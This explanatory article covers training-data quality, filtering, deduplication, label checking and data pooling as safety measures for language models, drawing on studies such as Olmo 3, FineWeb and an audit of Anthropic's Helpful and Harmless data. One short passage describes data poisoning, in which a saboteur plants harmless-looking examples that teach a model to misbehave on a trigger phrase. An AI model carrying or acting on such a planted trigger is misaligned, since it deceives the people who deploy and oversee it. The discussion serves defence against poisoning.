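# Training data quality and shared datasets as a safety measure

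## What are data quality and data pooling, and how could they make an AI system safer?

A machine-learning model learns most of its behaviour from examples, called training data, rather than from rules written by a programmer. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train on trillions of words from web pages, books, program code and conversations. Developers select, clean, label, mix and document this material, a process called data curation. The aim is to improve data quality, a term people use in several different senses. Data pooling means training on data that several organisations or sources contribute, whether or not anyone gathers it in one place.

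Safety researchers care about data quality and data pooling because a model that gives out dangerous instructions or repeats a falsehood may well have learned to do so from its training data. Changing the data is an obvious remedy. How well it works depends on the stage of training and on what the developer means by "quality".

### The stages of training

During pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model goes through an enormous amount of text, predicting each next token (the unit of text a model reads, usually a word or part of one). The training program compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that make it up, so that the correct token becomes slightly more likely next time. This procedure doesn't label sentences as true or decent, so the model learns whatever helps it predict, including grammar, geography and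 conspiracy theories. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but is an unreliable assistant. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025), an interview study of 14 open language-model projects, describes pretraining as the most resource-intensive stage.

Midtraining is a shorter run on more specialised material, typically including a lot of mathematics and code. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, describe it as a bridge between pretraining and posttraining. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and defines it as any intermediate phase that mixes specialised text with general pretraining text.

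Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers show it examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) or pairs of answers marked to show which is better (preference tuning). They may also let the model write its own answers and have a program or a judge score them (reinforcement learning). The data for reinforcement learning is largely a list of tasks and a way of scoring the answers, so a bad scoring rule is also a data problem in a loose sense.

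Many developers keep the contents of these stages to themselves. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published theirs, for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The pretraining mix consists largely of crawled web text and similar sources, along with academic PDFs converted to plain text. For midtraining the team chose code, mathematics and question-and-answer material, and deliberately added some instructions and written-out reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. A further short stage used long documents. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) sets out the token counts for the smaller Olmo 3 model next to those for SmolLM3, a small open model from the company Hugging Face:

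| Stage | Olmo 3 7B | SmolLM3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion tokens | 8 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining, including long documents | 150 billion | 3.2 trillion |
| Post-training | 45 billion | 37.5 billion |

The twentyfold gap in the middle row is partly due to loose terminology, since the SmolLM3 figure combines several later phases. The bottom row is more consistent, with post-training using less than one per cent as many tokens as pretraining in both cases. A team can hope to have people write or review the most sensitive part of its post-training data, but there is far too much pretraining data for people to read.

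### Four meanings of quality

Data management traditionally defines data quality as fitness for use, which means the same dataset can suit one task and be wrong for another. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) starts from this definition. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #6* gives the example of a model that predicts heart disease, which needs patients' histories and exact doses but in most cases doesn't need their phone numbers. The definition is correct, but it doesn't much help someone who has to decide what to delete from several trillion tokens. In work on language models, "quality" refers to at least four different properties, and a dataset can have some without the others.

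Data quality most often means usefulness for learning. Text is good in this sense if training on it makes the model more capable, and a quality filter is a rule or classifier that removes text that fails this test. Quality can also mean harmlessness, which depends on what the model might learn to do or say from a text. A safety filter removes text that might teach the model harmful behaviour. Correctness means that the facts are true and any labels (this scan shows a tumour, this answer is the better one) match reality. Known provenance means there is a record of where the data came from, under what terms, and what anyone has done to it since.

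Suppose a web crawler collects a review article about a dangerous pathogen. Like many real reviews, it is clearly written, carefully referenced and accurate throughout, including the pages on what makes one strain deadlier than another. A quality filter would rate it highly, and a fact-checker would find nothing to correct. A safety filter might still reject it, partly because an accurate article is more useful than a muddled one to someone planning harm. If the crawler found the article on a file-sharing site that had removed the author's name and the licence, the article would fail on provenance, whatever it contained. If someone had also swapped two numbers in a table, it would fail on correctness too, but the quality filter would still rate it highly.

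The term "high-quality data" can describe text that a safety team would want removed. Some developers also require the data's provenance to meet legal criteria before they use it. One participant in the interviews by Gopinath and colleagues said that their organisation trains its language model only on data with a permissive licence or an explicit contract. The same participant said that being unable to tell legal data from illegal data can paralyse the work.

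### Diversity, quantity and what exactly gets pooled

All four tests apply to a single document, whereas diversity is the range of people, languages and situations that a whole collection covers. A dataset can grow while covering hardly anything new. A specialist in decentralised AI told Gopinath and colleagues that when a team generates synthetic data from a handful of real samples, the new points cluster around the old ones. The boundary between categories, where more examples would help the model most, stays nearly empty.

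A product owner who analyses car crashes gave a sharper example in the same interviews. The worst crashes destroy the recording hardware, so they never enter the data, however many records the team collects from the same cars. The team could study 10,000 crashes and still lack the most severe 10%, which the product owner said includes 95% of the fatal accidents.

Pooled data may cover what a developer's own data lacks, but this depends on what the developers pool. Suppose two companies run chatbots, one mostly in English and one mostly in Hindi, and each has its own file of harmful requests. If they merged the files, each would gain examples in a language it had barely covered. They could instead pool labels, with both companies judging which answers to the same public list of requests are acceptable and then exchanging their judgments. That would catch errors of judgment but add no new situations.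 They could also pool model updates, as in federated learning. Each company trains a copy of a common model on its own file and sends only the resulting parameter changes to a coordinator, who combines them. This can improve coverage without either company sharing its file, but neither can then inspect the data the other used.

Linåker and colleagues point to a large arrangement of this kind, the BigScience Workshop, in which more than 1,000 contributors from 66 nations and 250 organisations built the language model BLOOM. Something like pooling also happens within a single company. In *Understanding the Dataset Practitioners Behind Large Language Model Development*, Qian, Reif and Kahng (2024) interviewed a Google engineer who described training sets that many separate teams add to and said "nobody really reviews it because you can't."

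### How data turns into harm

Data quality affects safety most obviously when training data contains wrong facts or wrong labels. An engineer working on driver assistance told Gopinath and colleagues that annotators had put lane markings in the wrong place in laser scans of the road. The automatic checks could not detect the error, and there were too many scans to check by hand. A model trained on such labels learns the wrong position for the lane.

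Hazardous knowledge is accurate data that a user could do harm with. A model that has learned the contents of the pathogen review can explain them at any level to anyone who asks.

Models also learn ways of behaving from their training data. This is easiest to see in driving, where a model imitates recordings of people and the team has to judge whether those people drove well. In one case that Gopinath and colleagues report, an uneven mix of regions in the training data biased the model's driving towards one direction. A language model trained on a lot of flattery or deceit might pick up habits similarly, though the driving case doesn't establish that it does.

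A dataset may also be missing cases, such as the fatal crashes. A model tends to behave least predictably in situations that its training data didn't include. Where the data is sparse, the model may also rely on a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but has no lasting connection to that answer.

In sabotage, or data poisoning, someone deliberately adds examples to the training data that teach the model a fault, such as misbehaving whenever a particular phrase appears. A competent saboteur will write examples that individually look useful, harmless and correct, so checking their provenance has the best chance of raising suspicion.

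These routes call for different and sometimes opposite remedies. Correcting errors in the pathogen review would make it more accurate but also more dangerous. Inspecting the documents in a dataset will not reveal missing cases; someone has to know enough about the world to notice that they are absent.

### Data cascades, and practice since

Researchers have learned how such faults affect working systems mostly by asking the people who build them. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) named the problem in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*. They define a "data cascade" as a chain of compounding events in which a data problem causes damage later. Between May and July 2020, they interviewed 53 practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa who were building AI for purposes such as cancer detection, lending and landslide warning. Of the 53, 92% had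 experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% reported two or more in a given project.

The most common trigger, affecting 54.7% of practitioners, was a physical world messier than the training data. Eye-disease models trained on spotless images failed when specks of dust appeared on the pictures. Traffic software stopped detecting violations after wind and rain shifted the cameras. Cascades of this kind could take two or three years to become visible. Engineers making decisions that needed a specialist caused problems for 43.4% of practitioners, including some of the same people. One team in India built a model to predict where poachers would strike, but its data left out most past attacks, which the team learned only after patrollers objected. A few teams deliberately added noisy images to their training data, and one practitioner said that this improved the model even though it made the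 dataset worse.

Sambasivan and colleagues found that careful people let this happen largely because of incentives. Work on models brought publications, jobs and prestige, while improvements to data were hard to track and nobody rewarded them. Clients had unrealistic expectations of AI and would not pay for careful data collection. University courses used clean practice datasets, but 74% of the practitioners had to collect their own data from scratch.

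The 92% is the share of practitioners who recalled at least one bad experience, in fields the researchers chose because the stakes were high. The researchers did not count early data faults that caused no later problems, so the figure can't be used to estimate how likely a given fault is to end in failure. Only five of the 53 practitioners worked mainly with language.

Later studies suggest that attitudes toward data quality have changed more than practice. Qian and colleagues interviewed ten Google practitioners, who all named data quality as their biggest challenge. But they did not agree on what it was, and all of them judged it by looking through examples in a spreadsheet. One described reading the first ten examples and then perhaps a few from the middle. A model developer said their team assumed the data was fine unless the trained model behaved oddly.

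Wang, Irion and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality*, surveyed 185 practitioners across 24 EU countries. Missing values were a problem for 43% of them, poor documentation for 41%, incorrect values for 33% and bias for 30%. Respondents who worked on fair representation were more likely to report bias as a problem (a correlation of about 0.58). Teams probably take up this work where bias is worst, so Wang and colleagues sensibly don't conclude that it is useless. The most common reason for fixing data was the model's performance, cited by 68%.

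Wang, Groth and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 practitioners in the EU for *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*, and several still described data work as invisible and unrewarded. One engineer, whose team traced the history of its data only when something had gone wrong, called a dataset from an untrustworthy source "a time bomb". Another admitted that they might try such a dataset anyway, to see if it helped. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) likewise reports that companies often give data quality lower priority than progress on the model. Gopinath and colleagues, who interviewed 16 practitioners in the spring of 2026, report a further reason that better attitudes won't fix. Each team is responsible for its own stage, no one is responsible for the whole chain, and a defect can pass through several stages that each look correct.

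These are small or self-selected samples, and most of the people in them don't work on frontier language models. They also record the problems practitioners face, which don't show whether better data would have made their systems safer.

### Two claims

Most people in the field start from the claim that better data makes safer models. *Building Safer AI from the Ground Up*, an online forum post, argues for a strong version of this claim but does not test it. It says that curating pretraining data would make harmful behaviour less likely, harden models against attack and even lower the risk of catastrophe. *Building Trustworthy LLMs*, the abstract of a talk at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, more cautiously treats good data as fundamental to safety but insufficient alone. Any test has to specify which meaning of quality it concerns, since a filter that makes a model more capable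 may not make it safer, or may make it less safe.

The other claim is that sharing data makes more models safe. *Question 2* from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI) is how to build a system that produces high-quality data for use within and across countries. Hugging Face argues that diverse data from many sources keeps a model from overfitting, which means learning the quirks of its training examples so closely that it fails on new ones. A developer with few examples of harmful requests, or none in Hindi, would gain the most. But one can accept the claim about quality and still doubt the claim about sharing, because a hidden fault in a shared dataset passes to everyone who trains on it.

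## How is training data checked and cleaned?

Nobody can read a dataset of several trillion tokens, so developers clean it with a series of programs that each run a test that takes little compute on every document. Most of these tests measure quality, meaning how useful a document is for learning. Developers also look for harmful content, wrong labels and unclear provenance, but their tools for this are weaker and they usually publish less about the results.

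Dolma 3, the dataset that Ettinger and colleagues built for Olmo 3, is one of the best documented recent examples. Most of it comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages run by a non-profit. The team started with 252.6 billion documents, crawled between mid-2013 and the end of 2024. Suppose one of them is a cycling club's web page explaining how to adjust a bicycle's brakes.

### Extraction and simple rules

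The archive stores the page as HTML, the code that tells a browser how to display it. An extraction program is meant to remove the code and keep the article. Common Crawl also offers ready-made plain text, but the developers of a Turkish language model chose not to use it because it contains leftover menus and boilerplate (*MoganBert-TR*, 2026). *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026), which describes the first open model from the company Reflection, reports that open-source extraction programs often corrupt or drop mathematics and code, so the team wrote its own. If extraction dropped a table of measurements from the brake page, no later step would restore it.

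A series of simple rules then filters the documents. In Dolma 3, a blocklist of web addresses, aimed at spam and adult sites, removed just under 1% of the original documents. Limits on length removed 40%, limits on symbols and non-alphabetic text 22%, and limits on repetition within a page 12.5%. Another program deleted stray lines such as "items in cart". A language classifier then discarded pages that scored too low for English. Finally, a rule flagged odd sentences, such as those with many capitalised words, and rejected any page where they made up a fifth of the text.

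About 15% of the documents remained after these steps. The process cost roughly $11,300 in rented computing, which is tiny compared with the cost of training and partly explains why developers accept such crude rules. The brake page would probably pass, but a bare list of spare parts from the same site would probably fail because it contains no sentences.

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) measured how much text several standard filters leave. They ran the filters on a random sample of about 670 million tokens from a version of Common Crawl that other researchers had prepared.

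| Filter | What it does | Tokens left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop words, alone | Requires at least two occurrences of very common English words such as "the" and "with" | 50.4% |
| Repetition, alone | Rejects pages with too many duplicate lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
| English, alone | Rejects pages that a classifier scores as unlikely to be English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | Applies all three, with other similar rules | 13% |
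| DCLM-Baseline | Adds deduplication and a quality classifier to RefinedWeb | 2.1% |

The English filter removes more than 70% of the text when it runs alone, but it removed only 2.4% of the original documents in Dolma 3, where it ran late in the sequence. The earlier rules had apparently already removed most pages in other languages. A filter's removal rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what ran before it.

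The 2.1% retention rate also depends on the size of the sample. Mohri and colleagues put the rate for the full DCLM-Baseline dataset, a widely used collection of filtered web text, at about 1%. The rates probably differ because a small random sample seldom contains two copies of the same page, so deduplication removes a smaller share of it. They measured retention as part of a separate argument that large models with enough computing power learn better without these filters.

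Simple rules also make systematic mistakes. The Reflection Team applied a standard set of rules to the technical web text it had selected for its final dataset and found that they would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in each technical subject, about 1.8 trillion in all. Rules written for prose can easily misclassify pages of equations or code as junk. The team avoided this by first sorting pages by subject, then writing separate rules for each subject.

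### Finding copies

The same text often appears many times in Common Crawl, because the crawler returns to the same sites and because sites copy each other. Exact copies are easy to find. A program computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the text, and keeps one document for each hash. This step alone reduced Dolma 3 from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion.

Near-copies are harder to find, because changing a single character changes the whole fingerprint. Comparing 12.8 billion documents pair by pair would take roughly 80 billion billion comparisons, so most developers use a shortcut called MinHash. It treats each document as a set of overlapping phrases, such as every run of five consecutive words. The Jaccard similarity of two documents, written *s*, is the number of phrases they share divided by the number that appear in either. If another site copies the brake page with a new header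 and footer, the two versions might share 360 phrases and each have 40 of their own, which makes *s* 360/440, or about 0.82.

To estimate *s* with little computation, the program gives every phrase a random-looking number and records the smallest number in each document. Each phrase in the two documents combined is equally likely to have the smallest number. The two recorded numbers match only if both documents contain that phrase, so they match with probability *s*. The program repeats this with many different numberings, which gives each document a list of smallest numbers.

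It then divides the list into *b* bands of *r* values each and flags two documents as likely copies if they agree on every value in at least one band. They agree on a given band with probability *s^r*. They fail to agree on any band with probability (1 − *s^r*)^*b*. The chance that the program flags them is therefore

1 − (1 − *s^r*)^*b*.

The developers of MoganBert-TR used 14 bands of 8 values. At *s* = 0.8, the chance of agreeing on one band is 0.8^8, or about 0.17. The chance of failing on all 14 is about 0.08, so the program flags roughly 92% of such pairs. At *s* = 0.5, the chance for one band is only 0.004, and the program flags about 5%. Ettinger and colleagues used 26 bands of 11 values, which makes the cut-off a little sharper:

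| Similarity *s* | Flagged with 14 bands of 8 | Flagged with 26 bands of 11 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 5% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 41% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 90% |
| 0.9 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Because some of the flagged pairs are not copies, Ettinger and colleagues rechecked the flagged groups, in most cases by computing the actual similarity of each pair. They kept the most recently crawled version from each group of copies, which left 9.8 billion documents. A final program searched for repeated passages of 500 bytes or more (around 80 English words), such as standard footers, and cut another 14% of the text.

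MinHash compares wording, so the procedure still misses translations and thorough paraphrases. Ettinger and colleagues also split the collection into 32 parts and searched each part separately for near-copies, so as many as 32 versions of one page could survive, one in each part.

Repeated text in training data is a privacy risk because a model is much more likely to memorise it. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) found that models trained on deduplicated data produced memorised text about ten times less often. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found that models generated a sequence that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times more often than one that appeared once. Removing duplicates makes a model less likely to reproduce someone's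 address, for example, but one copy of the address remains in the data, and a model can still memorise text that it saw only once.

Developers also put some of the repetition back. Dolma 3's developers removed copies so that they could choose which documents to repeat, and they allowed up to seven repetitions of the pages they rated best. This helps models learn, but it weakens the privacy benefit of removing copies for those pages.

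### Scoring pages for quality

Pages that pass the rules and the search for copies then get a quality score. For Dolma 3, Ettinger and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell good text from bad. The good examples were chatbot conversations, instructions with answers, and questions and answers from a forum where people explain things in simple terms. The bad examples were a sample of ordinary web text. In practice, the score measures how closely a page resembles a helpful answer, so clear instructions for making a weapon should score well, as should clear instructions for adjusting brakes.

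Classifiers of this type do not agree very well on which documents are good, and their judgments depend heavily on who trained them. The Reflection Team tested two popular ones on a small set of documents it had hand-picked as clearly good or clearly bad. It measured how often a classifier ranked a random good document above a random bad one, so guessing would score 0.5. The DCLM classifier scored 0.65, and FineWeb-Edu, which looks for educational text, scored 0.52. Reflection's own classifier scored 0.91. The comparison favours Reflection, which trained its classifier on its own notion of quality and chose difficult test cases, such as well-written documents on taboo subjects.

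Ettinger and colleagues also sorted pages into 24 topics, including adult content. On a held-out sample, their topic classifier found only 57.5% of the adult pages. This does little harm when the team uses topics to balance the mix of training data. But if a developer reused the classifier as a safety filter, it would let through more than four in ten adult pages.

### Personal data and test questions

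Removing personal data takes some judgement about context. A research paper and a bank statement can both show a person's name and employer, but only the paper is meant for the public. Ettinger and colleagues applied this distinction when cleaning the academic PDFs in Dolma 3. One language model checked the first page of each document for sensitive details, such as government identity numbers, or medical or employment details tied to a particular person. A smaller model identified the document type from the first 5,000 characters. The team then wrote rules about which types to keep. This removed 4.9% of the PDFs remaining at that point. Running two language models over every document takes far more computation than pattern matching, which developers usually use to find details like phone numbers and email addresses.

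Developers also try to remove test questions from the training data, a step called decontamination. A model that has seen a test's questions and answers can score well without having the ability the test is supposed to measure, and the same problem would affect a safety test. Developers usually look for runs of words that appear in both the test and the training data. The Reflection Team removed any training document that contained at least 30% of the distinct 13-token runs in a test item. *Dolma* (2024), which describes the first dataset in the series, instead loaded the test questions into the program it used to find duplicates.

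Ettinger and colleagues concentrated decontamination on midtraining and the long-document stage, reasoning that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. Their first version missed all the questions from one reading test because of a processing error, and it mishandled another test in which short questions follow a long passage. Decontamination can also remove too much. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports that the model's developers added a list of permitted phrases after the process deleted more text than they wanted.

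### Choosing the mixture

The last step is to decide how much of each kind of text to use. Ettinger and colleagues trained many very small models, each on a different mixture, and measured how well each did on a set of tasks. They used the results to predict how any other mixture would perform, and chose the one with the best predicted average, which contained much more science and software than the web does. In a test with larger models, average performance improved, although it fell on 13 of the 54 tasks.

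Within each topic, the team then favoured pages with high quality scores. In one of their examples, they discard the lowest-scoring 40% of pages and repeat the top 5% seven times. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the simpler method used earlier for DCLM-Baseline, which kept the top 10% of pages by score. The finished Dolma 3 mixture contains about 3.15 billion web documents, a little over 1% of the number the team started with.

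The tasks that guided these choices mostly covered mathematics, code, science and general knowledge. If a change in the mixture also made the model more likely to help with something dangerous, this procedure would not detect it.

### Checking human labels

In post-training, quality mostly means correctness. People or other models have usually labelled the examples, so a developer has to check whether the labels are right. Developers often start by having two people label the same examples and measuring how often they agree. This figure can be misleading because some agreement happens by chance. Suppose two reviewers label the same 100 chatbot answers, and each marks 90 as safe and 10 as unsafe. They agree that 84 are safe and 4 are unsafe, so they agree on 88%. But if they had assigned the same numbers of labels at random, they would still have agreed on 82% on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 ×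 0.1).

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance:

kappa = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.33.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The reviewers' kappa was low because they agreed on only 4 of the 16 answers that at least one of them considered unsafe, which are the answers that matter most for safety. By comparison, the Reflection Team reports a kappa of 0.82 between the language model it used to judge web pages and its own hand-picked labels. Those labels covered documents whose quality the team considered clear, so agreement on ordinary pages may be lower.

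When each example has only one label, developers can use a method called confident learning to find labels that may be wrong. They train a classifier on part of the data and have it predict labels for the rest, and repeat this until every example has a prediction from a classifier that did not train on it. Then they calculate the average probability the classifier gives each category on examples with that label. Suppose the average probability of being harmful is 0.7 for answers labelled "harmful". If an answer labelled "harmless" has a 0.9 probability of being harmful, its label is probably wrong. Developers can then review, relabel or drop the example.

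*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) applied this method to ten well-known test sets. It estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average, and at least 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a famous collection of labelled photographs. When people checked the labels that the method had flagged, about half were wrong. Deleting every flagged example would therefore remove many correctly labelled ones, and I'd expect unusual cases to be removed most often.

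Preferences are harder to check because there may be no correct answer. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that their labellers agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons between two answers. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found only about 63% agreement between the company's researchers and its crowdworkers. Guessing would give about 50% agreement, so kappa, which corrects for chance, is roughly 0.46 for the first figure and 0.26 for the second.

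Developers use such comparisons to train a reward model, whose scores then guide the chatbot's training. In the standard design, the difference between two answers' scores determines the probability that a person would prefer one of them. Suppose people prefer a careful answer to a reckless one 95% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of about 2.9. If labellers record the wrong choice at random in 20% of cases, they record a preference for the careful answer only 77% of the time (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05), and the difference shrinks to about 1.2. The reward model still ranks the answers correctly, but with less than half the margin. Consistent mistakes are worse. If labellers regularly prefer the more confident answer even when it is wrong, the reward model will learn to score it higher, and collecting more labels from the same people won't help.

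Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, estimated that 20% to 40% of the pairs in typical preference data are noisy. They deliberately added more errors and found that raising the error rate by ten percentage points could lower the trained model's win rate in comparisons by 30 percentage points. Removing pairs for which a model's confidence was low helped with some kinds of error.

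However, labellers can disagree without making mistakes. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that most disagreements came from causes such as vague requests, differences in taste about style, and different views on when a chatbot should refuse. It also found that standard reward models could not distinguish an answer that everyone preferred from one that a bare majority preferred. This is a serious limitation for safety data, because a developer who treats disagreement about refusals as noise settles a policy question by majority vote, perhaps without noticing.

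### The audit of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data

The dataset that Bai and colleagues collected is one of the most widely used sources of safety data. Crowdworkers talked to a chatbot, which offered two answers at each turn. They chose the more helpful answer in some conversations, while in others they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful answer, which made the other the "harmless" example. Anthropic largely let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

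Under this design, when both answers are harmful, the less harmful one still enters the dataset as the preferred answer. A developer who trains a chatbot to imitate the preferred answers without looking at what they were compared with may teach it to give harmful answers.

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited the dataset in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*. They examined its contents by hand and with automatic tools, trained models on it, and reviewed the 100 most influential papers that cited it. They found problems in the quality of the data and in how its creators had defined harmlessness, and showed that these could lead models to treat demographic groups differently. For example, a group's name may appear mostly in hostile conversations, so the model learns to refuse when it sees the name, even in an innocent question. These faults matter more than they would in one company's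 private dataset because so many papers relied on this one.

### Keeping records of where data came from

Some of these problems would be easier to spot if every dataset came with a proper description. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru and colleagues, first released in 2018) proposed a standard format, modelled on the sheets that accompany electronic components. A datasheet covers what the dataset contains, why its creators made it, how they collected and cleaned the data, what it is suitable for, and who maintains it. For the Helpful and Harmless data, a useful datasheet would describe the crowdworkers and their instructions, and state that "preferred" does not mean "safe".

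A datasheet depends on its writer's honesty and knowledge, and the writer may not know the dataset's full history. In *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2025) traced nearly 4,000 public datasets to their original sources. Most were text datasets for post-training. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences, but over 80% of the content came from sources that restricted commercial use. For more than 55% of the content, the dataset's licence was inconsistent with the source's terms.

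Information about licences and sources gets lost as people repackage datasets again and again. Longpre and colleagues had to recover it by tracing datasets back through code repositories, websites and papers. Text written by language models, which was the fastest-growing source, adds another step because the company behind the model may restrict how others use its output.

Developers can also keep records automatically. The Reflection Team assembled its entire pretraining dataset before training began and linked every stretch of tokens to the document it came from. If someone discovers that a source contained poisoned or illegal material, the team should be able to work out exactly when the model trained on it. Someone still has to identify the bad material by other means, and the record is of little use to outsiders unless the company publishes it.

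### What developers disclose about filtering

Developers' reports tend to be much more detailed about usefulness than about safety. The Reflection Team gives the number of tokens left after each stage of quality filtering, broken down by subject. Removing near-copies cut its English web text from 111 trillion tokens to 52.7 trillion, simple rules then cut it to 19.5 trillion, and quality classifiers cut it to 9.7 trillion.

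The report describes safety filtering in a single paragraph. The team says it removed sexually explicit and similar material, along with sensitive personal data, but doesn't give thresholds, error rates or how much it removed. It adds that future filtering will include detection tailored to individual harms, which suggests that this model's filters had little or none. In the introduction, the team says it filtered "harmful content", so someone who read only that part might assume it had done more.

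Other reports from 2026 vary in how much they disclose. The developers of JoyAI-LLM Flash used a classifier to find "policy-prohibited data", a phrase that doesn't tell outsiders what the policy prohibits. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), on a model for European languages, is more specific. Its developers sorted Russian text into 200 clusters by vocabulary and removed those with keywords related to geopolitics, history, war and LGBT topics. People can criticise this decision only because the developers disclosed it. Such a broad rule would remove independent war reporting as well as propaganda, and much of what gay Russians have written about their own lives.

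The largest companies have traditionally said less about how they clean their data. OpenAI said in its system card for GPT-5 (2025), a document about the model's testing and risks, that it filtered out personal information and used safety classifiers to exclude harmful material such as sexual content involving minors. Anthropic mentioned deduplication and classification in its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (2025). Neither company said how much its filters had removed or how much harmful text they had missed.

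The amount a filter misses is the more important figure for safety, and a developer can estimate it by having people check a random sample of the text that passed. Very rare material requires a more targeted sample. The Reflection Team used one for a different problem, pages on which its text-recognition software had got stuck repeating itself. It oversampled pages that were likely to be faulty, corrected the results for this, and reported that its detector caught 92% of the faulty pages and wrongly flagged 0.06% of clean ones. It published no such figures for harmful content.

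## Does filtering for quality still pay as models and computing power grow?

Developers usually choose a quality filter by training identical models on differently filtered text, with the same computing budget for each, and keeping the filter whose model scores best. These experiments have favoured harsh filtering for years. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, pointed out that the filter for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, discarded about 98.7% of its data. Gao also found that aggressive filtering can make a model worse, and suspected that a classifier's score stops tracking quality once a developer selects too hard for it. Computing budgets have grown greatly since then, and a filter that works best at a small budget may not suit a large one.

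### Same model, same budget, different data

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, compared versions of their training data while building FineWeb, a public collection of 15 trillion tokens from Common Crawl. They trained more than 70 models with 1.71 billion parameters each and changed only the data. Most tests of a filter used about 28 billion training tokens. They trained two models on each version of the data, using a different random sample for each, so that the result didn't depend on a single sample.

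Most filters helped a little. Three rules that the team devised, such as removing pages where hardly any lines end in punctuation, cut 22% of the tokens and raised the average score on eight tests by about 1%. Selecting educational pages helped much more. A language model rated 460,000 pages for educational value from 0 to 5, a small classifier learned to imitate the ratings, and the team kept every page that scored at least 3, which left a dataset of 1.3 trillion tokens called FineWeb-Edu. With this selection, scores after 350 billion tokens of training rose from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Models also reached the same score with much less computing. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while one trained on the next best public dataset took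 about 300 billion.

Unsurprisingly, school-like text helps with school-like tests. Penedo and colleagues set the threshold at 3 as a compromise between these tests and others, such as one about everyday situations. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu were also worse than models trained on plain FineWeb at predicting Reddit posts and tweets in African American English. If a chatbot has to understand everyone who writes to it, this makes it less reliable in a way the exam scores don't measure.

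In one experiment, the team removed near-copies across all 96 of its Common Crawl snapshots, which deleted as much as 90% of the oldest ones. For a snapshot from 2013, a model trained on the remaining 10% did worse than one trained on the deleted text. The remaining text contained more advertising and more lists of keywords. Good pages probably stay online longer, so they appear again in later snapshots and the program deletes the early copies.

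DataComp-LM turned such comparisons into a public contest, with a fixed pool of 240 trillion tokens, fixed training recipes and 53 tests. It found that scoring pages with a classifier was the key step in building a good training set. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting dataset, DCLM-Baseline, scored 64% on MMLU. That was 6.6 percentage points above the best earlier model with open training data, though the two models differed in more than their data.

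### Good data wears out

A filtered dataset is smaller, so a developer with plenty of computing power has to train the model on the same pages more than once. Earlier research on language models, which Mohri and colleagues cite, found diminishing returns after about four epochs, or full passes through the dataset. At some point the model learns more from a new mediocre page than from a good page it has already seen many times.

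In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) found the point at which filtered data stops beating unfiltered data for CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. They compared training on a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs with training on only the best 10%, as selected by a popular filter. When each model had seen 128 million examples, counting repeats, the filtered data gave an average accuracy 7.5 percentage points higher on 18 tasks. The lead then shrank, and after about 450 million examples the unfiltered pool gave better results. By then, the model trained on filtered data had seen each pair more than 30 times.

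Their explanation gives each example a value that decays with repetition. In a standard scaling law, a model's error after *n* examples is

error = *a* × *n^b* + *d*,

where *d* is the error that no amount of data removes and *b* is a negative number. The further *b* is below zero, the faster the model learns. Goyal and colleagues assume that *b* shrinks towards zero each time the model sees the same data again:

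*b* on viewing *k* + 1 = *b* × (1/2)^(*k*/*τ*).

The half-life *τ* is the number of repeats after which the exponent *b* has halved. Good data starts with a stronger *b*, but a small pool is repeated more often, so its *b* weakens sooner. The best filter therefore depends on the training budget. Keeping the top 10% to 20% of pairs worked best at 32 million examples, while keeping 40% worked best at 640 million.

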